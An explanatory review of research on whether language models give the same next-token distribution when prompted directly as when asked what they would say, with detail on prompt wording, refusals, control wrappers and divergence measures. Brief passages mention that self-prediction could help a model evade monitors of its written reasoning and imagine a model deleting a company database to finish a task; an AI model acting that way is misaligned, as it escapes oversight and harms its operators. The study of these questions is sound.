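# Do Language Models Predict the Same Next Token When Asked Directly and When Asked What They Would Say?

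## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. To find out how a model responds to a prompt, one can give it the prompt and read the result, or quote the prompt and ask what it would say in response. If the model can correctly predict its own response, the two results should agree. Since about 2023, researchers have been checking whether they do, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by several groups that asked models hypothetical questions of this kind.

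*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that reads roughly "What is the next country: Laos, Peru, Fiji". Given to a model on its own, this is a direct prompt. Inside a question, as in "If you were asked 'What is the next country: Laos, Peru, Fiji', what would you say?", it becomes a wrapped prompt, and the words around it are the wrapper. The prompt is useful because the list has no obvious pattern, so there is no correct answer to look up, and whatever country the model names is a fact about the model, not about geography. The paper gives "Togo" as the model's answer, while the example answer in the discussion under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong forum post about the same work, is "Honduras".

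The comparison is between two sets of probabilities. After the direct prompt, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, such as "Togo" or "Honduras". It does the same after the wrapped prompt, and the two sets may differ.

If asking works, people can learn how a model would behave without running it in the situation that worries them. This saves nothing for the country prompt, since asking also takes a run of the model, but it helps when the real run would be slow, expensive or dangerous. For example, an operator could find out by asking, rather than from experience, that a model with access to the company's servers would delete a database to finish a task. But *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that can anticipate its own outputs may also be better able to evade people who monitor its written reasoning.

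### From text to a next-token distribution

Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and so on, all from a fixed vocabulary. The language model takes the whole sequence of tokens and calculates one number, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and this list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, gives the example of a text that begins "Thanks for all the". The model assigns a probability to "fish", written P(fish | Thanks for all the), and to every other possible next word, however implausible.

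At this point the model has produced only probabilities. To get text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence, runs the network on the longer sequence, and repeats. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop and the simplest rule for picking a token, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. The alternative is sampling, where the program draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten.

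Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The program divides every logit by the temperature T and then applies softmax:

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens matter, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 0.1 about 0.98 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, provided that a single token has the highest logit, as Machine Learning Mastery's *Decoding strategies and output control* notes. Temperature never changes which token is most likely, but it does change the probabilities, so comparing two distributions means little unless both come from the same temperature.

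Researchers usually work with log-probabilities, the logarithms of these numbers, mostly because they are convenient. The probability of an answer that spans several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. If a tokenizer splits "Honduras" in two, and the model gives the first piece a probability of 0.2 and the second piece, given the first, 0.99, the whole word has probability 0.198. In natural logarithms, that is −1.61 plus −0.01, or −1.62. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less likely text.

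In pre-training, developers show the network a huge amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that actually came next. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) writes the objective as maximizing a sum of next-token log-probabilities. At each position during training, the model is given the true preceding text, not its own earlier guesses.

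Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Given "What is the next country: Laos, Peru, Fiji", it may well put much of its probability on a comma, because lists tend to go on. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers turn base models into chat models partly by fine-tuning them on example conversations between a user and an assistant. Researchers can then fine-tune a chat model again for their own purposes.

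A chat model, like any language model, continues a sequence of tokens, but its sequence contains special markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A chat template converts a list of messages into such a sequence. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, formats can differ even between chat models fine-tuned from the same base. A direct prompt to a chat model therefore sits between markers, and the next-token distribution of interest is the one right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

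Chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A model allowed to write this text could respond to the wrapped prompt by first answering the direct one and then copying that answer. Naphade and colleagues forbid chain of thought so that the model cannot simulate its own response first. Binder and colleagues also forbid it when a model predicts itself, but they say they do so because they hypothesize that basic introspective abilities do not depend on it.

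### Why the two forms need not agree

A person asked "what would you say if someone asked you for the next country?" will usually just think of a country, so we expect the same answer as if they had been asked directly. There is less reason to expect this agreement from a language model. Naphade and colleagues describe a model as a policy, a rule that maps each sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next token. The rule is like an enormous table with one row for every possible text. The direct prompt and the wrapped prompt are different texts, so they have different rows, and they agree only if those rows contain roughly the same probabilities.

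The same parameters generate all the rows, and the wrapped prompt contains the full text of the direct one. But the wrapped run does not have the output of the direct run, which happens separately, if it happens at all (Binder and colleagues collect the direct answers in a separate context). Nor does the wrapped run repeat the direct run's computation as an intermediate step. In the usual design, what the network computes at each token depends on all the tokens before it, so putting "If you were asked" in front changes how it processes even the words "Laos, Peru, Fiji". A wrapper that comes entirely after the direct prompt is a partial exception. A base model then processes the direct prompt exactly as it would in the direct run, and later positions can use the result but need not.

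Pre-training does not guarantee that the two answers agree either. Its objective rewards the model for assigning high probability to the next token of each training text, and has no term that compares one row of the table with another. Most internet text in which somebody says how they would answer a question was written by people about themselves. A model that continues such text well has learned what people tend to say they would say, which could easily differ from what the model itself outputs. Training might still produce agreement as a by-product, but showing this would take experiments, because it can't be inferred from the architecture.

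Naphade and colleagues compared two such runs in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They gave it ethical dilemmas with two options and used a technique called the logit lens to read off which option the model favoured at each layer of the network. In the sample they show, the direct and self-predicting runs diverge at layer 60. Some divergence is desirable here because, unlike in the plain case, the self-predicting prompt asked which option the model would choose after a chain of thought. The sample still illustrates that the self-predicting run is a separate computation and not a replay of the direct one.

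*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a counterfactual situation. Its remedy is to let the model send the counterfactual prompt to its own API, the interface through which programs call the model, so it can see its actual decision rather than predict it.

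### Hypothetical consistency, in symbols and in words

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) formally defined the agreement in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. In their notation, p is a prompt and p′ is a template, a string with one blank. The function f(p′, p) fills the template's blank with p, and g(p) is the text the model produces from p by greedy decoding. The sign ∼ between two strings means that they have the same meaning.

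A template p′ counts as a hypothetical transformation if filling it with a prompt never changes the prompt's meaning:

f(p′, p) ∼ p, for every prompt p.

A model is hypothetically consistent if, for every prompt p and every template p′ of that kind,

g(p) ∼ g(f(p′, p)).

A model is consistent if its response to the wrapped prompt means the same as its response to the direct prompt, for every prompt and every wrapper. Their example is the question "What is the best movie of 2022?", to which a model responds "Everything Everywhere All At Once". The model is consistent on this pair if it gives the same title when asked what its response to that question would be, and inconsistent if it gives "Turning Red".

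This requirement follows from a more general one, self-consistency. Chen and colleagues call a model self-consistent if it always gives responses that mean the same to prompts that mean the same. By the first line above, a wrapped prompt means the same as the direct prompt, so a self-consistent model must respond to both alike. This interested them because some questions take several steps. To give the running time of the best movie of 2022, for example, a model has to choose a movie without being asked for one, and it would be odd if it chose a different movie from the one it names when asked.

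Under a literal reading of the definition, a model fails if it is inconsistent on even one pair. Chen and colleagues think no model is likely to pass, so they measure the share of pairs on which a model is consistent. This share was low for the GPT-3 and GPT-4 models they tested. The definition also compares only greedy outputs, not full distributions. If a model gives "Togo" a probability of 0.35 after the direct prompt and 0.95 after the wrapped one, and "Togo" ranks first both times, the model is consistent on this pair even though the two distributions are far apart. Conversely, when "Togo" and "Honduras" are nearly tied, a tiny shift in probability can swap them and make a consistent pair inconsistent.

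### Does the wrapped prompt mean the same thing?

The first of the two formulas assumes that "What would your response to p be?" is a paraphrase of p. This seems harmless for the country prompt, but it is much less so for "What is the capital of Australia?"

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The true answer to the direct prompt is "Canberra", but the true answer to the wrapped prompt, which asks what the model would say, is "Sydney", so the two prompts don't mean the same thing. Because the formula has to hold for every prompt, one such failure disqualifies the template for all prompts. Instructions cause a similar problem. The right response to "Delete the file notes.txt" is to delete the file, but a model asked what it would say to that instruction should leave the file alone.

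Chen and colleagues also state that two prompts mean the same only if putting either of them into any template gives results that mean the same. But "How many words are in the text '_'?" is a template. A wrapped prompt has more words than the direct prompt inside it, so the answers differ, and on a strict reading the two prompts can never be equivalent. This is a limited objection, because Chen and colleagues say they use equivalence loosely, and their experiment, in which the model picks its own continuation out of five options, does not depend on it. But the argument that any self-consistent model must be hypothetically consistent does.

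The second formula mostly doesn't depend on the first. Even if the prompts aren't paraphrases, we can still want g(p) ∼ g(f(p′, p)) for another reason. The wrapped prompt asks what the model would output, so the answer is true only if it matches what the model does output. On this reading, a model that answers "Sydney" to both prompts succeeds. If it answers "Sydney" to the direct prompt and "Canberra" to the wrapped one, it has named the right capital in the second answer but wrongly predicted its own output.

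So the same match can mean two things. If the wrapper only rewords the prompt, a match shows that the model is stable under rewording, which is a good property but has little to do with self-knowledge. If the wrapped prompt is a question about the model, a match is a correct self-prediction, though still some way short of introspection in the strict sense. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) defines that sense as a report that rests on internal states beyond what the input reveals and comes from representations of those states.

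Most of the LessWrong discussion is about which reading fits a given model, and this is still disputed. A sceptic suggested that fine-tuned models may have learned to ignore the words "if you got asked this question" and answer what is left. Defenders of the work replied that their wrapped prompts require something the direct prompt does not, such as a particular letter of the response, so the model has to perform an extra step. The sceptic answered that a model could perform that step on "the next country in this list" just as well as on "my response". The country prompt cannot settle the dispute, because a model that ignores the wrapper and a model that predicts itself would both give the same country.

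## Writing two prompts whose next tokens can be compared

Suppose a chat model replies "Honduras" to the direct prompt "What is the next country: Laos, Peru, Fiji". Asked "If you were asked 'What is the next country: Laos, Peru, Fiji', what would you say?", it replies "I would say Honduras." The answers agree, but the next-token distribution after each prompt covers only the first token of the reply. Most of the probability is on "Honduras" after the direct prompt, and on "I", or perhaps a quotation mark, after the second. An experimenter who compared the two distributions would wrongly conclude that the answers differ.

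The same comparison can also show agreement where there is none. If the two replies are "The next country is Togo" and "The answer would be Honduras", both distributions put most of their probability on "The" and are almost identical, even though the countries differ.

Chat models can put nearly all their probability on one way of starting a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat model Gemma4-31B-it gives its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Forcing the model to start with a less likely token barely changed how often it solved the problem, so the first token carried little information about the answer. The base version of the model had a flatter distribution, and forcing its twentieth choice instead of its first lowered the share of correct solutions from 70% to 55%. A one-word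 reply leaves less room for an opener than a long maths solution does, but the experimenter still has to make sure that the reply starts with the answer.

### Getting the answer into the same position

The easiest remedy is to ask for a bare answer. Binder and colleagues put instructions such as "Respond only with a single number and nothing else" in their direct prompts, and similar ones at the end of their wrapped prompts. This works with any model, even one that returns only text. But any instruction added to the direct prompt must also be added to the copy inside the wrapper, or the model is predicting its response to a different prompt. The wrapped prompt then contains two format instructions, one for the hypothetical reply and one for the actual reply. These agree when the wrapper asks for the country but conflict when it asks for the country's second letter, and Binder and colleagues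 mention models that gave a whole word when asked for one character.

A fixed answer prefix puts the opener in the text, so it doesn't rely on the model following instructions. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, add "My answer is" after most of their questions about language and read the distribution that follows. For the country prompt, the same prefix should follow both the direct and the wrapped version, because many tokenizers treat "Honduras" at the start of a reply and "Honduras" after a space as different tokens. The prefix hides refusals, because a model that would have declined to answer has to continue as if it had agreed. The experimenter also needs to control the start of the reply, which some commercial services don't allow.

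Another option is to ignore most of the distribution and score a few candidate answers. Song and colleagues use two candidates per item. Their direct measure is log P(w₁ | C) − log P(w₂ | C), where C is the text so far and w₁ and w₂ are the candidates. If "Togo" has probability 0.02 and "Honduras" 0.01, the difference is log 2, about 0.69, however much probability sits on "I". In most of their questions about language they number the candidates, ask the model to reply "1" or "2", and ask twice with the order reversed:

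Δ = ½ [ (log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)) ]

In prompt p₁ the first candidate is number 1, and in p₂ it is number 2. If a model is equally biased towards "1" whichever candidate it stands for, the bias raises the first bracket and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out. But the experimenter has to pick the candidates, and a model that would otherwise answer "Chad" will still show a preference between Togo and Honduras. The method also needs logits, which is why Song and colleagues tested only open models.

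Chen and colleagues made the wrapped prompt multiple choice. One of their direct prompts is an unfinished Wikipedia passage about a quilt, which davinci-003, the largest GPT-3 model in their main experiment, might continue with "notable figures whose". The wrapped prompt lists that phrase with the article's real continuation and the continuations of three smaller models, in random order and lettered A to E. The correct answer is the letter of the model's own phrase. This mostly avoids having to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing. However, the direct prompt produces words and the wrapped prompt produces a letter, so their next-token distributions can't be compared entry by entry. The model also only has to recognise its own phrase, which it might do without being able to produce it.

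Two details of that design affect the scores. Only a letter counts, so "notable people whose" would be marked wrong even though it means nearly the same as the right option. Chen and colleagues therefore say their figures are probably a lower bound, though guessing, which succeeds one time in five, raises them. They also put between one and ten solved examples before each wrapped prompt and none before the direct ones. The examples teach the format, but they also show the model which earlier continuations were its own. A plain wrapped prompt would not give the model that evidence about itself.

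In multiple-choice tests of chat models, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the option with the highest first-token probability was often not the one the model chose in its written answer. First-token scores were also more sensitive to the format of the prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first-token answers to changes in the question, except in Mistral, the one tested model whose first-token and written answers mostly matched. An experimenter who reads probabilities from a chat model should therefore also generate some replies and check that they match the probabilities.

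Finally, one can compare words instead of tokens. Naphade and colleagues ask for the k-th word of a reply and count a match if the words are the same apart from case and punctuation. They prefer words partly because some tokens only finish a word already begun and are trivial to predict. Comparing words works across tokenizers and needs no logits, but it reduces each distribution to a single word.

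For the country prompt, it is reasonable to combine an instruction to reply with only the answer, the same answer prefix in both runs, and a check on how much probability falls on country names right after the prefix. If country names get only a few percent of the probability in either run, the alignment has failed and the comparison isn't worth making.

### The wordings in use

Chen and colleagues have four templates, each ending with the answer options and the word "Answer:". Applied to the country prompt, three of them would begin like this:

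- I predict that the next 3 words after "What is the next country: Laos, Peru, Fiji" would be
- Given the prompt "What is the next country: Laos, Peru, Fiji", my next 3 words would be
- I predict that after the context "What is the next country: Laos, Peru, Fiji" the next 3 words I would say are

The remaining one opens with "Given the context". They average over all four because models are sensitive to wording, but the templates differ in meaning as well as wording. The first doesn't mention the model's own output, so a model could reasonably read it as a question about how the text continues. In the Wikipedia experiment, the article's real continuation was one of the options. It would be the best answer under that reading, but the scoring marks it wrong. The solved examples may have cleared up the ambiguity, since their answers were always the model's own words, but we can't tell from an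 average over the four templates.

Binder and colleagues begin some prompts with "Suppose you were asked the following" and others with "Previously, you were asked the following question". The direct prompt follows, and then a question about the response. Most of these questions are about a property of the response, because a model could answer a request for the whole response by ignoring the wrapper. But in one version, which they call "Identity", the question is "What is the response you gave?", with an instruction to give only that. This wording comes closest to a pure comparison of distributions, since a correct reply has the same tokens in the same positions as the direct reply. However, it falsely states that the model has already responded. The direct run took place in a separate context, so the model could fairly reply that there was no earlier exchange, a problem that the "Suppose"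 wording avoids.

Naphade and colleagues give the question without quotation marks and follow it with a task: "Predict the {k}-th word you will output when answering this question normally". They add that the temperature is 0, which identifies the response they mean, and ask for the word in JSON. The answer comes after a brace and a label, several tokens into the reply, while the direct reply is ordinary prose. Their sample JSON contains the word "The". Many replies begin with "The", so a model that copied the sample would sometimes predict its first word correctly by accident. Their main text gives k as 1 to 10, but their appendix gives it as 1 to 3. The difference matters because later words depend on more of the reply.

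These wordings put the response in the past, the conditional and the future. A past-tense question might lead a model to look for a record of the response, and a future-tense one might lead it to make a forecast. The published results can't show whether tense matters, because the wordings differ in too many other ways, but an experimenter could test this by changing only the tense.

Quotation marks show where the direct prompt begins and ends. Without them, the model can mistake an instruction inside the direct prompt, such as "answer in one word", for an instruction about the prediction. But the model may also open its reply with a quotation mark to match, so the reply-only instruction should rule that out. A direct prompt that already contains quotation marks needs a different delimiter, such as a line break before and after it.

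One wording from Song and colleagues avoids most of these problems by putting the wrapper first. It asks which of two words is most likely to come next in the following sentence, then gives the start of the sentence. For the country example, both prompts could end in "Laos, Peru, Fiji," so that the next token in both is the start of a country name. The weakness is that a model can ignore the question and just continue the last words of the prompt, and the result wouldn't let us detect this.

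### What surrounds the prompts

Both prompts should pass through the same chat template. If the direct prompt is entered as raw text and the wrapped one as a user's message, they differ in format as well as wording. Both runs should also use the same system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation starts. Some chat templates insert a default system prompt when the experimenter supplies none. Even with matching system prompts, the wrapper "if you were asked" doesn't specify which system prompt the imagined conversation has. If the real one is "Answer in French", it is unclear whether the imagined reply should be in French too. The simplest solution is to use no system prompt in either run, or to state in the wrapper that the instructions would be the same.

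Many recent models write a chain of thought before the visible reply, and some services hide it. A model asked what it would say could therefore answer the direct prompt in its hidden reasoning and copy the result. In the direct run, the first visible token comes after sampled reasoning, so its distribution depends on which chain of thought the model wrote. Naphade and colleagues tell the model not to think step by step, but a request in the prompt is less reliable than a setting that turns reasoning off. GPT-5.2, one of the models they study, has such a setting, which they vary from none to extra high. Without one, the experimenter can't be sure that the model answered without reasoning first.

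### When the model declines to predict

A chat model may refuse to answer a wrapped prompt. Binder and colleagues quote a model that said it was "not capable of predicting what I would have said", and report that models without special training refused about half of the hypothetical questions but mostly complied with the direct prompts. They dropped every item on which the direct response was a refusal or in the wrong format. They counted a refusal of the wrapped prompt as a wrong prediction so that a model could not improve its score by refusing selectively, although they had not seen this happen.

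The rule is defensible, but it combines how often a model answers with how well it predicts itself. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 wrapped prompts and predicts 30 of the others correctly. Its score is 30%, but its accuracy on the prompts it answers is 60%. If fine-tuning then stops the refusals and that accuracy stays the same, the score doubles although the model has become no better at predicting itself. The 60% alone would also be misleading, since the model may have answered only the easy prompts. Both numbers are therefore needed, along with the refusal rate.

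In a next-token distribution, refusals appear as probability on words like "I" and "Sorry". Scoring only candidate countries discards this probability, so the experimenter should record it separately. *My Answer is C* reports that first-token scores are least trustworthy on questions where refusal is likely. If the model would refuse the direct prompt, then "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" in reply to the hypothetical prompt could be a correct prediction or a refusal to predict, and we can't tell which from the text. Binder and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping those items, but then the experiment can't show whether a model can predict its own refusals.

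### Prompts whose right answer changes inside a wrapper

Direct prompts that ask about the conversation they appear in are unsuitable with any wrapper, because the wrapper changes that conversation. For example, when "What is the first word of this conversation?" is asked directly, the right answer is "What". In "If you were asked 'What is the first word of this conversation?', what would you say?", the real conversation begins with "If", while the imagined one still begins with "What". A mismatch might only mean that the model answered about the real conversation. "How long is this message?", "What did I say before this?" and any request to repeat the text above have the same problem.

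You can find such prompts quickly by putting an irrelevant sentence in front of each one and checking whether the correct answer changes. The country prompt passes, since its correct answers don't depend on where the list appears. Prompts that fail don't belong in the main comparison, but they can make a small separate test. A model that answers "If" has taken the quoted question to be about the real conversation, while one that answers "What" has at least kept track of the imagined one.

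### Control wrappers

Even with aligned positions and suitable prompts, a wrapped prompt is longer than a direct one, puts the original text in quotation marks, asks for a prediction, and mentions the model. To separate the effects of these differences, the experimenter needs wrappers that make only some of the changes. In the table, the dots stand for the direct prompt. Every version should end with the same reply-only instruction and prefix.

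| Prompt | Wording | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What is the next country: Laos, Peru, Fiji | – |
| Neutral | Complete this text: "…" | Extra words and quotation marks |
| About language | Which word comes next after "…"? | A question about how text continues |
| Another assistant | If another AI assistant were asked "…", what would it say? | A speaker whose reply the model has to predict |
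| Self | If you were asked "…", what would you say? | "You" in place of the other assistant |

If the neutral wrapper already moves the distribution far from the direct one, much of the mismatch under the self wrapper may come from quoting the prompt, so it would be premature to call that mismatch a failure of self-prediction. "Complete this text" is a flawed neutral wrapper here because it invites the model to add several more countries to the list. "Answer this question" is better when the direct prompt is a question, and running both takes little extra work.

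Song and colleagues wrote two closely matched prompts, one about language and one about the model. The first asks which word is "a better continuation" of a text, and the second asks which word "are you more likely to produce". They have a similar pair for whole sentences, with a variant that adds "as a large language model". If the model gives the same answers to both versions, a match with the direct run may reflect only what it has learned about language in general. Their main analysis doesn't use this contrast because it averages over the wordings.

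The most informative contrast is between the last two rows, which differ in little except who is supposed to be answering. If a model predicts its own direct response equally well under both, the word "you" isn't improving its prediction. This would not prove that the model knows nothing about itself, because it might use its own response as its best guess about any assistant. A higher match under "you" is better evidence of self-knowledge, but the word doesn't guarantee that the model is predicting itself. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned some models to predict a different model's responses but kept "you" in the wrapper, so the correct answer to "what would you say?" became what the other model would say. They expected tens of thousands of examples to be enough for a model to learn the other's behaviour despite this wording, and said that early experiments supported this.

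## Measuring how far the two distributions agree

Once the answer starts at the same position in both runs, the experimenter has two lists of probabilities and needs a number for how far apart they are. Binder and colleagues illustrate one of their measures with a model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when naming an animal. We can use these as the direct distribution, assuming each animal is a single token, and suppose that the wrapped prompt gives "cat" 70%, "bear" 15%, "bat" 5% and "I" 10%, because the model sometimes begins with "I would say".

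The crudest comparison is top-token agreement, which, like hypothetical consistency, depends only on the model's first choice. It checks whether the most probable token is the same under both prompts. Here that token is "cat" both times, so greedy decoding would start both replies with the same word. Over many pairs of prompts, the result is the share of pairs that agree. This is the right measure if the model will run at temperature zero and the less probable tokens don't matter.

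Total variation distance uses all the probabilities. With P for the direct distribution and Q for the wrapped one,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

where the sum runs over every token v. The differences are 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, so the distance is half of 0.40, or 0.20. Zero means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no token in common. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, also give an equivalent definition that is easier to interpret: the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of outcomes. In the example that set is "cat" or "I", with probability 0.60 in the direct run and 0.80 in the wrapped one. So no property of the first token can be more than 20 percentage points more common in one run than in the other. The gap for a particular property can be much smaller. The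 second letter is "a" in 70% of direct answers and 75% of wrapped ones, so an experimenter who compared only second letters would see a difference of 5 points.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how badly someone would do by using one distribution to forecast draws from the other:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

For the animals, this is 0.60 log(0.60/0.70) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.15) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.05), or −0.092 + 0.208 + 0.069 = 0.185 nats, using natural logarithms. This means that the wrapped probability is about 83% of the direct probability, on a geometric average over the direct answers. Putting the direct distribution first suits the subject because the wrapped answer is supposed to predict the direct one.

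Pinsker's inequality, which *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses for text distributions, bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation distance, but the reverse doesn't hold. In the example, the bound is 0.30 and the true distance is 0.20.

### Why the reverse divergence is infinite

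Swapping the distributions gives KL(Q ‖ P), which measures how well the direct distribution predicts wrapped answers. The token "I" has probability 0.10 in the wrapped run but zero in the direct run, so it contributes 0.10 × log(0.10/0), which is infinite. This makes the whole divergence infinite, however closely the distributions agree on other tokens. In KL(P ‖ Q), "I" contributes nothing, because each token is weighted by its direct probability.

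Softmax never produces an exact zero, so the zero must come from something else, such as rounding, a limit on how many tokens the interface shows, or a small number of samples. If the experimenter replaces it with a tiny number, the result mostly reflects the number chosen. With a direct probability of one in a million for "I", the reverse divergence is 1.12 nats, and with one in a billion, it is 1.81. Price and colleagues make the same objection to pseudocounts, small amounts that researchers add to every count to avoid zeros, and they prefer total variation partly because it stays between 0 and 1.

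Another option is to drop "I" and divide the remaining wrapped probabilities by 0.90, so that they add up to one again. The animals then have wrapped probabilities of 0.778, 0.167 and 0.056.

| Measure | What it tells the experimenter | All tokens | Without "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | Whether greedy replies start the same way | Yes | Yes |
| Total variation | The largest gap in the probability of any set of tokens | 0.20 | 0.178 |
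| KL(direct ‖ wrapped) | How poorly the wrapped run forecasts direct answers | 0.185 | 0.079 |
| KL(wrapped ‖ direct) | How poorly the direct run forecasts wrapped answers | Infinite | 0.071 |

The KL divergence from direct to wrapped falls by −log 0.90, or about 0.105. More than half of the original divergence therefore came from the opener rather than from disagreement about animals. Total variation hardly changes, because renormalising also raises "cat", which was already too high. Some of the dropped 0.10 may belong to refusals, so the experimenter should report it alongside either column.

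*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from P and Q to their midpoint. It can't be infinite, because the midpoint gives some probability to every token that either distribution does. For the animals it is 0.054 nats with "I" and 0.019 without, against a maximum of 0.693. In the high-divergence samples that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the divergence, and these were the first pieces of meaningful words. Listing the largest contributions is also useful for wrapped prompts, because it shows whether the gap comes from "bear" or from "I".

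For next-token comparisons, total variation and KL(direct ‖ wrapped) work well together. Total variation is robust and easy to interpret, while KL becomes large when the wrapped run assigns almost no probability to an answer that the model actually gives. KL is also more convenient for longer replies, because the divergence between whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Total variation doesn't decompose this way, as Price and colleagues note, and it can saturate when the distributions are far apart.

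### Sampled answers and their ceiling

Many experiments compare replies instead of probabilities. For example, an experimenter might draw a direct reply and a wrapped reply at temperature 1 and count how often they match. If the two distributions were identical, both replies would be "cat" with probability 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, "bear" with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 and "bat" with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so they would match only 46% of the time. Two replies to the direct prompt would match equally often, so an experimenter who found 46% agreement would be wrong to report a failure rate of 54%.

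A model that reproduces its own distribution would be expected to score that figure, but other models can score higher. In the example, samples from the wrapped distribution match direct samples 47% of the time, slightly more often than samples from a perfect copy would. A model that always replied "cat" to the wrapped prompt would reach 60%. Sampled agreement rises when a model gives the most common reply more often, so a score as high as a perfect copy's doesn't show that the distributions are the same.

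Studies that compare rates over many prompts also need a ceiling, because measurement noise limits how high a correlation can go. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would show a given behaviour in an evaluation. The best method let them see the exact questions, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the measured rates. The median score was only 0.27 of the ceiling, so noise alone does not explain the low correlation.

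Sampling error is a separate problem. With n samples, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.11 for p = 0.6 and n = 20. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 100 samples, and to 0.01 about 2,400. Twenty samples per prompt can be enough for an average over a thousand prompts, but they give only a rough estimate for any single prompt.

Small samples also make distributions look further apart than they are. Two sets of 20 draws from the same direct distribution have, on average, an estimated total variation distance of roughly 0.15, although the true distance is zero. With samples this small, the 0.20 in the example would be hard to distinguish from zero. KL divergence is even harder to estimate from small samples. "Bat" has a wrapped probability of 0.05, so it is missing from 20 wrapped samples 36% of the time. If it is missing there but appears among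 the direct samples, the estimated KL divergence is infinite.

Reading log-probabilities removes this sampling error, but they also vary between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that when GPT-4.1 was sent the single letter "x" over two weeks, its log-probabilities fluctuated around an average. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such variation is significant except for probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a probability of 0.60 is more affected than one of 0.99.

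The remedy is to compare the direct prompt with itself as well as with the wrapped prompt. Price and colleagues call the distance between a system and an independent copy of itself the self-noise floor. They compared pairs of software backends running the same model, and two of these pairs looked equally far apart with one query per prefix. When they averaged over repeated queries, one pair's distance shrank to the floor, while the other's settled at a positive value. If the gap between direct and wrapped runs also shrinks to the floor with averaging, it was only noise.

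Both prompts should also go through the same service with the same settings. Price and colleagues ran identical weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on two popular inference engines and found a total variation distance of 0.586 between the engines' distributions over 500-token texts. The distance grew with length, so comparisons of first tokens are less affected. Still, an experimenter who asked the model directly through one provider and asked what it would say through another could mistake a difference between providers for a difference between prompts.

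### When the interface hides the probabilities

Some services return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) used the top 20 and assigned the remaining probability to one extra token called "other", so that the total was 1. This also works for comparing prompts, but merging tokens can never increase the distance between two distributions, so the result is a lower bound. If "bat" and "I" both fall under "other", its probability is 0.10 in the direct run and 0.15 in the wrapped one, and the total variation distance comes out as 0.15 instead of 0.20. The named tokens also have to be the same in both runs. When a token is on only one list, its missing probability on the other is at most that of the last token shown there.

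An answer can also appear as any of several tokens, for example with and without a leading space. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all accepted versions and averages over repeated calls, but warns that a short list may leave out some versions. If the service rescales the displayed probabilities to add up to one, or reports probabilities that don't match how often the answers come up, the method ignores those probabilities and counts answers instead.

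A service may show the log-probability of only the top token but let users add a bias to any token's logit. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to recover the other probabilities. The experimenter uses binary search to find the smallest bias that makes the target the top token. Subtracting that bias from the original top token's log-probability gives the target's original log-probability, because the two tokens are level once the bias is added. In the wrapped run, "bat" needs a bias of log(0.70/0.05), or 2.64, to match "cat". Subtracting 2.64 from log 0.70 gives log 0.05.

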